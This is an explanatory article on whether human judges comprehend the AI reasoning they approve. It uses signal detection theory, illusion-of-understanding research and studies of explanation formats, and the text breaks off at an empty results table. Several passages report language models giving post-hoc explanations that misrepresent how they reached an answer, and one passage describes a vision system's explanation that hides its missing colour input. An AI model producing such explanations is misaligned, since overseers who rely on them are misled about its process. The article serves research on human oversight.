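# Do human judges understand the AI reasoning they endorse?

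## What would show that a judge understood a piece of reasoning and did not merely approve of it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasoning along with their answers. A model may write pages of text before giving the result of a mathematics problem, or add a list of reasons when it recommends a medical treatment. People read this text and judge it by scoring it, choosing it over another text, marking its steps as correct, or simply acting on the answer.

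Developers use judges' verdicts to train new models, and AI oversight researchers hope to use them on questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. Both uses depend on people approving of good reasoning more often than bad. The more ambitious plans also depend on people approving of it because they understood it, which is open to doubt. A reader can approve a proof because it looks like a proof, or accept a diagnosis because the system has been right before, and the rating form doesn't distinguish that approval from the approval of someone who worked through every line.

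A judge is a person who rates, ranks or accepts a piece of AI reasoning, and an AI judge is a model that does the same. An endorsement is a judge's favourable verdict, whether a high rating, a preference vote or the words "this is correct". Comprehension is the understanding a judge can show when tested, by answering questions on the argument, finding its errors or applying it to a new case. Perceived understanding is how well judges say they understood.

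### What people judge, and what their verdicts do

The texts that come up for judgement differ in what it takes for them to be good.

- A reasoning trace is the full step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Many commercial products show a reasoning summary in its place, a shortened version, and a judge cannot check whatever the shortening removed.
- A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after it has produced the answer. It can be a sound argument and still give a false picture of how the answer came about.
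- A proof should establish a mathematical statement beyond doubt from stated assumptions, so a single gap can sink it. Researchers in mathematics education have a detailed model of what comprehending a proof involves.
- A debate transcript records two AI systems arguing for opposing answers before a judge, who picks a side. At least one of the two answers is wrong, so nobody can judge a debate well by approving of whatever sounds reasonable.

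Human endorsements of AI reasoning affect how models are trained and which answers people accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce text that the second model scores highly. If judges reward confident formatting, the language model learns to produce it. Judges also label individual steps of a solution as right or wrong, so that training can use the working as well as the final answer. In debate, the judge's verdict determines which answer people take away and, where developers train the debaters, which debater earns the reward. A user who relies on an answer also endorses it, even without rating it.

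### One wrong step and a right answer

Take a small problem. Two classes of 20 pupils sit the same test. One class averages 70 marks and the other 80. What is the average over all 40 pupils? Suppose a model writes:

1. The first class averages 70 and the second averages 80.
2. The average of a combined group always equals the average of the groups' averages.
3. (70 + 80) ÷ 2 = 75.
4. So the overall average is 75.

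The answer is right, but step 2 is false. The rule works here only because the classes are the same size. If the second class had 30 pupils, the total would be 1,400 + 2,400 = 3,800 marks over 50 pupils, an average of 76, but the rule would still give 75.

Each step in this text is easy to follow. The sentences are plain and the sum in step 3 is correct, so a judge who only follows the steps will probably approve of the reasoning.

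Seeing why steps establish a conclusion takes more understanding. The steps here leave a small gap, because averaging 70 and 80 gives the correct overall mean only if the two classes are the same size. A judge who sees this can also give the full argument, which is that 20 × 70 plus 20 × 80 makes 3,000 marks, or 75 for each of the 40 pupils. This judge may also approve of the trace, since someone who knows the subject can mentally add "because the classes are equal" while reading and mark the trace as correct.

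Finding where reasoning fails is another separate achievement. A judge might flag step 2 because they half remember being told at school never to average averages. Without knowing why that warning exists, they might then wrongly reject the 75 along with the rule.

Process understanding means knowing how the model used the text to reach its answer, which is different from following the argument on the page. The four lines don't show how the model used them. It may have applied the rule in step 2, or it may equally have added up the marks in computations that never appear as text and produced the rule as a plausible explanation. To find out, somebody has to change the class sizes or a step, for instance, and see what happens to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) draws on a causal analysis of this kind, with interventions on steps. An engineer who ran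 the model on a hundred different class sizes could learn exactly when it weights the averages and might still be unable to explain to a pupil why the weights matter.

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how", each of which can range from shallow to deep. Their example is a short program that prints a counting song about 99 bottles. A learner with a shallow grasp knows that the indented lines repeat as long as the counter stays above zero, while one with a deep grasp also notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles" and sees that the same kind of loop could keep retrying a download over a bad connection. People can also have one kind of knowledge without the other. Native speakers of English, for instance, use "I am reading" and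 "I read" correctly but mostly cannot explain the choice. Buschmeier and colleagues reserve the word comprehension for "knowing that". A judge of AI reasoning needs some of each kind, because a test can include tasks like spotting the "1 bottles" fault and reusing the loop.

The class-average trace also shows why experimenters must choose whether to score answers or arguments. A judge who endorses the trace is right if the experimenter scores answers, but has given a wrongful approval, meaning the endorsement of an incorrect answer or argument, if the experimenter scores arguments. Two studies that choose differently can therefore report opposite results about the same behaviour.

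### Trusting the source

Someone who has watched a model solve thousands of arithmetic problems correctly has a good reason to accept its answer of 75 without reading the working. People trust calculators and pharmacists in the same way, and would get little done otherwise. But this trust is based on the source's record, which would support the answer just as well if the working were gibberish.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets of decisions that people made with and without AI advice. In one of them, the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely above chance. These people would have judged more reviews correctly if they had followed the AI more often, but they would not have understood deceptive reviews any better.

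Deferring to the model is sensible for a user in a hurry, but it is a problem when the user's verdict is meant to check the model. A preference vote based on trust in the model feeds the model's reputation back into its own training and adds no information about the text being judged. In a debate between two copies of one model, the model's good record gives the judge no reason to favour either side, because both copies share it.

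In practice, people check some steps of an argument and take others on trust. A mathematician checking a proof will accept a well-known theorem and go through the new lemma line by line, and this is competent reading. So a fair test of comprehension has to specify which steps the judge should be able to verify. It also helps to include a version with a broken step, without telling the judge, since a judge who relies on the source's track record will approve that version too.

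### Five tests, and how to pass them without understanding

Asking people whether they understood is not enough, because their perceived understanding of a model often differs from their actual comprehension, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023), a position paper without results, proposes a study design that measures comprehension separately from confidence in one's own understanding and contentment with the explanation. Only answers to factual questions count towards comprehension, while "The explanation was easy to interpret" counts towards contentment. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), users rated raw traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lowest for comprehensibility and found summaries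 and post-hoc explanations easier to understand. These ratings are evidence of legibility (how easily a reader can follow and check a text), or at least of how legible the text felt, but they don't show whether readers of the summaries could have found a mistake in them.

Comprehension questions directly test whether a reader understood the text. In the study behind *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays reasoning traces as interactive graphics, participants read one trace at a time and answered nine questions. They had to summarise the model's main strategy, name the step at which the model became confident in its answer, say whether and how the model verified its work, estimate what share of the reasoning went into verification, and list any redundant steps. Summarising the strategy requires understanding the whole trace, but some of the other questions can be answered with less understanding.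 For example, a reader can find the step where the wording turns confident by scanning for phrases like "so the answer must be", without following the mathematics. An answer about when the model "became confident" also describes only the text, which may not match the model's computation.

Small and colleagues test whether readers recognise what an explanation leaves open. In their sample explanation, a loan is rejected because the applicant's income is €42,000. They then ask readers whether a larger monthly repayment would change the decision, and the options include "can't say" as well as "don't know". The explanation gives no basis for an answer, so a reader who has understood its limits should choose "can't say". Most comprehension tests ask only about what a text contains, so a reader can pass them while badly overestimating how much the text establishes.

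Error detection is closer to what oversight needs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that human oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before unfair outputs can be detected. Judging reasoning poses a milder version of this problem, because experts can disagree about whether a skipped step is a gap. A judge who objects to everything will detect every error, so a test should also include correct reasoning and count false alarms, which are errors reported in that reasoning.

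A stricter test is error localisation, in which the judge must name the step where the reasoning goes wrong. A judge who guessed would pick step 2 of the class-average trace one time in four, and would find the faulty step in a fifty-step trace one time in fifty. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to AI judges, which had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that sometimes broke one of the user's criteria. In 98% of the cases where a judge rejected a faulty recommendation, it also named the broken criterion, which the paper calls a "right-reason hit". A judge can still name the right step without understanding the error. A planted error may stand out through a change of style, and the judge with the half-remembered school rule would pass by naming step 2. A correct trace has no error to locate, so the test cannot show that anyone understood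 why a good argument works.

Asking a person to predict the model's output on a changed input tests something different, their understanding of the model itself. Rong and colleagues describe several forms of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the input to bring about a given output. In failure prediction, the person says when the model will be wrong. In the example, a judge could be asked what the model will answer if the second class has 30 pupils. Someone who believes that the model uses the rule on the page should say 75, and someone who thinks that it adds up the marks should say 76. But a good model is usually right, so a person who only knows how to work out averages will predict its answers well and appear to understand its process. The informative cases are therefore those in which the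 model errs. Rong and colleagues also cite a warning from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that simulation makes sense as a measure only for models simple enough for a person to simulate. For larger models, they suggest easier questions, such as whether raising one input pushes the prediction up or down.

Transfer to a new problem is perhaps the most demanding test. After reading the trace, the judge gets a problem with three classes of different sizes and must solve it without the model's help. Success is hard to fake, but the judge may have learned the method in school rather than from the trace, so the experimenter needs either a test beforehand or a comparison group that never saw the trace. Failure is also ambiguous, since the new problem may just be harder. If the trace contains a false rule, a judge who understood the trace perfectly but did not catch its error will apply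 the rule to the new problem and get it wrong.

### Scoring the verdicts

Most experiments with human judges collect something simpler than any of this, namely approvals and rejections on a mixed set of correct and incorrect items. Two proportions describe the result completely:

H = P(approve | correct), the share of correct traces that the judge approves

F = P(approve | incorrect), the share of incorrect traces that the judge approves

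F is the rate at which judges approve flawed reasoning. In statistics, this is called the "false-alarm rate" because any mistaken "yes" counts as a false alarm. In error-finding, however, a false alarm is an objection to correct reasoning, and its rate is 1 − H.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, turns H and F into two more telling numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Each item produces some inner impression, in this case of how sound the trace seems. Correct traces make a better impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge approves whenever the impression clears a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect traces, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the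 position of the threshold relative to the neutral point between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell good reasoning from bad. A negative c means the judge is inclined to approve, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to.

Precision and the Brier score are also common measures. Precision is the share of the judge's approvals that fall on correct traces. For the Brier score, the judge states a probability p that each trace is correct. The score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

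Now give two judges the same 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among 50 correct traces | 45 | 30 |
| Approvals among 50 incorrect traces | 35 | 20 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.90 | 0 |
| Precision | 56% | 60% |

Judge A is right on 45 approvals and 15 rejections, and judge B on 30 of each, so both are 60% accurate over 100 items. A's hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.70, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and a bias of c = −½(1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90, toward approval. B's rates are 0.60 and 0.40, with z-scores of 0.253 and −0.253, so its d′ is 0.51 and it has no bias. A is right on 45 of its 80 approvals (56% precision), and B on 30 of its 50 (60%).

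B has the higher precision because A accepts 80 traces, 35 of them incorrect. A has the higher d′ because A's few rejections are more often right, with 15 out of 20 falling on an incorrect trace, against 30 out of 50 for B. On the theory's assumptions, A could reach about 65% accuracy by moving to a neutral threshold, while B is already at the neutral threshold and would gain nothing by moving. A therefore needs to be stricter, while B needs to get better at telling correct traces from incorrect ones. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar case in industry, where quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies that work would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

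A judge casting a preference vote chooses between two texts and so has no threshold for approval to set. Stanislaw and Todorov note that accuracy in such forced-choice tasks measures discrimination without bias, provided that the judge does not already favour the first or second position. By their conversion formula, A would pick the correct trace from a pair with one correct and one incorrect trace about 70% of the time, and B about 64%. In RLHF, the two texts are often both right or both wrong, and the vote then has to depend on something other than correctness.

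Calculating a Brier score requires the judges' stated probabilities as well as their votes. If both judges say 90% when they approve and 10% when they reject, each scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. They are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match their actual accuracy. If each instead states the true probabilities for approvals and rejections (56% and 25% for A, 60% and 40% for B), A scores 0.234 and B scores 0.240, so A is slightly ahead again.

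Accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect traces. With 90 correct traces and 10 incorrect ones, the same habits would make A 84% accurate and B 60%. With the mix reversed, A drops to 36% and B stays at 60%. In both cases, d′ and c do not change. Because a strong model is right most of the time, accuracy can overstate how well a judge who approves freely tells correct traces from incorrect ones.

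*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of performance and reliance miss whether a system's design has changed how much evidence its users require. Berger and colleagues apply the formulas for d′ and c to AI advice, with H as the rate at which people accept correct advice and F as the rate at which they accept incorrect advice. They count only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. Across the ten datasets, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people distinguished good advice from bad rather poorly and were reluctant to accept either. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or c when the AI also explained its judgement.

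The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how far a threshold can move, though only for AI judges. They kept each recommendation and its evidence fixed and varied how detailed the accompanying trace was. The five AI judges together caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the traces grew more detailed. Its overall accuracy must have fallen from around 70% to little over half, and an accuracy score would not reveal that the additional mistakes were all rejections of correct recommendations. (Rejection is the "yes" response in that study, so a negative c means readiness to reject.) Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift of threshold, which is plausible, but detection was so near the ceiling that the study provides little evidence about d′.

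The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common repair, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to each count of approvals and 1 to each number of trials. The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect items follow normal curves of equal spread, and testing this requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 traces of each kind, the gap of 0.25 between A and B is smaller than its standard error of about 0.4, so this evidence does not justify promoting A.

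Even a large and reliable d′ would not prove comprehension. Suppose that 45 of the 50 correct traces and 35 of the 50 incorrect ones end in a whole number. A judge who reads only the final answers and approves every whole number would reproduce judge A's column exactly. In real sets of traces, the cue might be length, tidy notation or a confident tone. A judge can also understand an argument fully and still wrongly approve it, because the error is in a figure that the text took from elsewhere.

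A better design removes the cue by copying a trace and changing only one step, so that only judges who read that step have a basis for rejecting it. Judges who reject the trace must name the step. They then solve a fresh problem, as does a group that never saw the trace. A judge who rejects the class-average argument, identifies step 2 as the error and calculates an average of 76 for classes of 20 and 30 has given about as much evidence of comprehension as a practical test can provide. That evidence would not show how the model arrived at 75.

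## Why do people feel they understand explanations that they do not?

Asking judges whether they followed a piece of reasoning is much easier than testing them with planted errors and new problems, and many studies of AI explanations only ask. But *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experimental study of online teaching videos, describes learners' overestimation of their own understanding as "rather the rule than the exception". Most of the evidence for this overestimation comes from work on household devices, psychology and classrooms. Researchers have since found some of the same mistakes in people who read explanations of AI systems, but few have measured both how well readers thought they understood and how well they actually did.

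### Zips, toilets and Bluetooth speakers

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 everyday objects, such as a zip and a can opener. Participants first learned a seven-point rating scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating the objects, they explained in writing, step by step, how four of them work, with a cause linking each step to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

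People claimed more understanding before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and later studies found it in children and in experts as well as novices.

General overconfidence doesn't explain why people overrate their understanding of how things work, because they overrated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, on film plots, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. People usually notice when they don't know a capital because no name comes to mind, but someone who half-knows how a zip works can picture one, knows what the slider is for and has closed thousands of them, so they don't feel ignorant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes a similar explanation, that when people consider how something works, they instead answer the easier question of whether they know how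 to operate it. Ordinary English encourages this substitution, since someone who asks "How does this work?" while holding a phone and a Bluetooth speaker wants pairing instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio.

Easy access to answers may make people overestimate their understanding even more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that when people judge how well they understand something, such as a flush toilet, they partly count what they could find out from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

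A judge of the class-average trace can make the same swap. They know what an average is for and how to calculate one, so step 2, the false rule about combining averages, looks familiar. If someone asked them why the rule should hold for any two classes, they would have to supply a mechanism and might notice that there isn't one. Rating forms rarely include that question, so they collect the equivalent of Rozenblit and Keil's first rating, from people who have not yet tried to explain anything.

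The fall in ratings is only a change in self-report. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. A person who has just struggled to explain how a zip works may therefore lower their rating of how well they understand something quite different. Part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence, so researchers can't judge from its size how well the person understands any particular device. To find out which of the two ratings was more accurate, they have to compare both with the person's answers to test questions.

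Comparing self-ratings with test scores can exaggerate overconfidence. In the related Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that some of this effect is regression to the mean, though researchers disagree about how much. People who score lowest on a test do so partly because of bad luck that day, so their self-ratings will look inflated even if they judged their usual ability fairly.

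### Irrelevant detail and empty labels

Readers already have an illusion of explanatory depth, and the text of an explanation can add to it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions and explanations of psychological phenomena, such as the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones restated the finding. For example, a bad explanation of the curse of knowledge might say that people overestimate how many others know a fact because they are poor at judging what others know. Half of the explanations of each kind also included neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they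 found each explanation.

Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with three groups: 81 novices, students on a neuroscience course, and neuroscience experts. According to a commentary from the radio station KNKX (2013), even the non-experts were quite good at telling circular explanations from non-circular ones without the irrelevant neuroscience, but did significantly worse when it was included. In signal detection theory, this is a loss of discrimination and not only a more generous threshold. The experts rated good explanations lower when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

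Why it worked on the others is less clear. A British Psychological Society commentary on later experiments points out that the extra sentences may have hidden the circularity. If so, readers missed that the finding and its restatement were the same because there was more text between them, not because brain science impressed them. KNKX's commentary raises another possibility, that people are sometimes swayed by science in general and that neuroscience has no special effect. In each case, a reader approves of an empty explanation padded with technical material, so the difference matters less to someone collecting verdicts on AI reasoning than to psychologists studying the particular influence of neuroscience.

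The term "seductive allure" covers two claimed effects, one of written neuroscience and one of brain images, and the first has replicated much better. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, report that other experiments have since reproduced the effect of written neuroscience, though Weisberg has a stake in the result. McCabe and Castel had reported that pictures of the brain make scientific claims more convincing, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* counts two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate their findings. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, find little support for the claim that such images have undue influence. They add that an image that carries real information ought to persuade people somewhat. The same is true of technical detail in a reasoning trace,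 since the argument sometimes depends on it.

People can also like an explanation that says very little. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* collects earlier findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to what they explain. Language models can produce any amount of length and any number of labels. Adding "by the group-averaging principle" to step 2 of the class-average trace would have given readers no more information, but these findings suggest that some of them would have liked the trace better.

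Numbers may make AI explanations seem better than they are, as neuroscience did for the explanations Weisberg's participants read. In 2024, Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations of an AI system. This casts doubt on the idea that training protects people, which the neuroscience experts' ratings might otherwise suggest.

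### How the learning felt

People also judge how well they understand something by how easy it felt to learn. When a lecture or text is easy to follow, they may take that as a sign that they have absorbed it. Solving problems themselves shows them the gaps in their knowledge, which can feel like failing to learn.

Some classroom results fit this. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found that undergraduates felt they had learned less after active sessions, in which students work on problems, than after lectures. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in courses with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. These survey answers can't show whether anyone was mistaken, because students who say they learned less may actually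 have learned less.

Medical students showed the opposite preference in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, where they felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, or that the subject made the difference. The questionnaire may matter too. Its four items covered self-perceived learning, enjoyment, the instructor's effectiveness and the wish to have all courses taught this way, and the students favoured the active sessions on all four. A high "feeling of learning" score could therefore largely reflect enjoyment.

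A finished reasoning trace is more like a lecture than a problem session, because the model has already done every step and the reader only has to follow along. Reading one may well feel like understanding it. But the medical students are a reason to doubt that this is true of all readers.

### Explanations of AI systems

In the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations of AI models generally raised people's perceived understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. These findings come largely from different experiments. The survey classifies 22 of the studies as measuring perceived understanding and 25 as measuring tested understanding, but only nine as measuring both, so the other 88 can't show whether the two differed in the same people.

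In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what an AI system cannot do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and justify each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, the system received a greyscale copy of the picture, while participants saw the colour original and did not know about the change. The researchers kept only pictures that the system got right in colour and wrong in grey, so they could attribute each error to the missing colour. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Everyone rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

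The researchers had hoped that the explanations would reveal the defect and that readers would mark the system down on colour in particular. Instead, ratings of every ability went up on the greyscale items. Average colour ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged across systems from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. Ratings of overall competence rose by similar amounts.

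These ratings are still low, because people could see that the answers were wrong. The higher colour ratings are also understandable. In one item, the system wrongly said that the season was autumn, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The trees in the picture were green, so a reader who checked would find that the system had named their colour correctly. But the system had seen only grey trees and was apparently guessing from the fact that trees are usually green. Closer reading would only have strengthened the mistaken belief that it could see colour. The experiment is evidence that people can follow an explanation and still come away with a false idea of the model that produced it. It isn't direct evidence of an illusion of explanatory depth, because participants rated the system and not their own understanding.

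The main outcome in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) was how well people felt they understood a model. The researchers showed 128 people seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain a model's predictions, such as a heatmap over a circuit board that marks where the model detected a possible defect. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once beside a text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On five-point scales, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Average trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, found slightly larger gains.

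Truss and colleagues then examined how much of the extra trust went together with extra felt understanding. The texts raised felt understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of felt understanding went with 0.682 additional points of trust. Multiplying these gives 0.239 points, nearly all of the total 0.255-point rise in trust. This doesn't show that felt understanding causes trust. The same people gave both ratings for the same page, so a favourable overall impression would raise both, and the researchers say their analysis doesn't prove a causal mechanism.

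The experiment did not test comprehension. Nobody had to read a value off a chart, predict what the model would do with a changed input or find a mistake in a text. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. They also accept that the texts may really have helped people, or may have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. For the second possibility, they cite Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, who brought the illusion of explanatory depth into research on explainable AI in 2021.

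Some details of the experiment make the second explanation hard to dismiss. People spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, although each text had six parts. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed it. The circuit-board text also ended with a statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain how the model finds a defect. Of the seven scenarios, the circuit board had the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53 points, though it also started from the second-lowest rating and so had more room for real improvement. In addition, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one of the checks for attention and honesty, though leaving them out changed the averages very little.

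### When explanations teach more than people notice

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, measured both felt and tested understanding in the same people. Their 112 participants guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation, then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, and a third saw its error rates as well. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each detail had influenced the model, both for that person and on average. After each of 16 cases, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they understood the model's decision-making. At the end they took a nine-question test about the model.

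The group with explanations did better than the prediction-only group on most of the test, including naming the details that mattered most to the model, choosing which changes to a profile would flip its prediction, and predicting its output for a new profile. The charts didn't directly show the answers to the last two kinds of question, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Asked to pick the most influential detail for one particular person, 64.3% of the explanation group got it right and nobody in the other three groups did.

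That last contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from one multiple-choice question, and random guessing in three groups of about 28 people should have produced some correct answers, so a wrong option was probably very tempting. The explanation group had also been introduced to the charts, and Papantonis and Belle admitted only those who then answered at least two of three practice questions correctly. Some of the group's advantage may therefore come from the introduction and the screening rather than the explanations.

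Despite the large difference in test results, the explanation group did not feel they understood the model any better than people who had seen only predictions (p = 0.774). Papantonis and Belle suggest that the prediction-only group assumed the model reasons as they do. People who had seen confidence figures or error rates without explanations felt they understood least, presumably because this information reminded them that the model could be wrong. Felt understanding also varied with things that have little to do with how the model works. It was 4.6% higher when the model's confidence in its prediction was high and 3.2% higher when participants were confident in their own predictions.

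These participants gained process understanding, but the explanations had no detectable effect on how well they caught the model's mistakes. Participants saw a profile with the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was right, and all four groups did about equally well. Papantonis and Belle attribute this to practice, since every group had done a very similar task throughout the experiment. Knowing which information a model uses may also be little help in working out what a stranger earns.

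In other experiments, changing the explanation affected tested and self-reported understanding differently. Papantonis and Belle describe a study by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations of single predictions improved tested understanding, while explanations of the model's overall behaviour improved self-reported understanding. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who showed non-experts the inner workings of a system. The participants did better on the test but felt they understood less. The detail seems to have overwhelmed them, or perhaps it gave them a more accurate idea of how much there was to know. A later study with similar explanations found the opposite pattern. The researchers thought the subject might be responsible, since one system dealt with student admissions and the other with finance.

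People can underestimate their understanding as well as overestimate it, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount for overconfidence. In Cheng and colleagues' study, that correction would have lowered the scores of the participants who had learned the most.

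## Do people prefer the reasoning formats that they can check best?

Developers who want people to catch a model's mistakes must choose how to lay out its reasoning. The same solution can appear as numbered steps, as a plan followed by the working, or as a series of short questions and answers. Asking users which layout they find most helpful is quick and cheap, but their answers are a good guide only if people prefer the layouts in which they find errors most reliably. Research on older kinds of explanation had already given reasons to doubt that they do.

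### Earlier doubts about ratings

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five ways of explaining a model's decisions about texts and rows of data. Participants tried to predict the model's output on new or altered inputs, with and without explanations. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that nobody could succeed just by working out the true answer. Very few of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

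In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for decisions that people make with an AI's help. Participants' trust in a system and their preference between systems did not predict how well they performed with them. Experiments in which people predicted the AI's output were also a poor guide to performance. This is a problem for tests like Hase and Bansal's, because someone can get better at predicting a model without getting better at the task it assists with. Papantonis and Belle later found the same pattern in participants who learned a good deal about an income model but caught no more of its mistakes.

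In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the prediction test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers. The researchers found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 often misled people in this way, and that plausible explanations didn't help people predict a model's answers any better than implausible ones did.

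Predicting a model's behavior tests whether a judge understands the model's process. A judge who only wants to know whether a written argument is sound needs to find its errors, and people might still prefer the formats that make errors easy to find.

### One solution in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured preference and error-finding in the same people. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve each problem in six formats:

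- A direct answer comes from a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning. GPT-5 evidently wrote some working anyway, since participants could pick out steps in it.
- Plain chain of thought comes from adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.
- With self-consistency, the model solves the problem several times and the most common answer wins.
- Plan-and-Solve puts an explicit plan before the working.
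- Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- Buffer of Thoughts retrieves a general template for that type of problem and fills it in.

A Plan-and-Solve version of the class-average trace would start with a plan to find the two averages and then combine them. A Least-to-Most version would be split into subquestions about the average of one class, then the other, then both together. In a Buffer of Thoughts version, the false rule about combining averages would probably be in the template, before any numbers appear.

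Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in classes at Oregon State University. They drew problems from three standard test sets, which cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotPotQA), and logic and symbol puzzles (BBH). They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. Each participant worked on three problems from a single set and saw each one in all six formats, in random order. On one problem they answered questions about the structure of the reasoning, on another they looked for errors, and on the last they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it, and how easy it was to understand.

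For the error-finding problem, the researchers planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the six versions and left the rest correct. Participants named the faulty step or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end of the session, they chose the format they found most helpful overall for evaluating AI outputs.

| Format | Preference votes | False alarms on correct traces | Right step named | Reliance (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
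|---|---|---|---|---|---|
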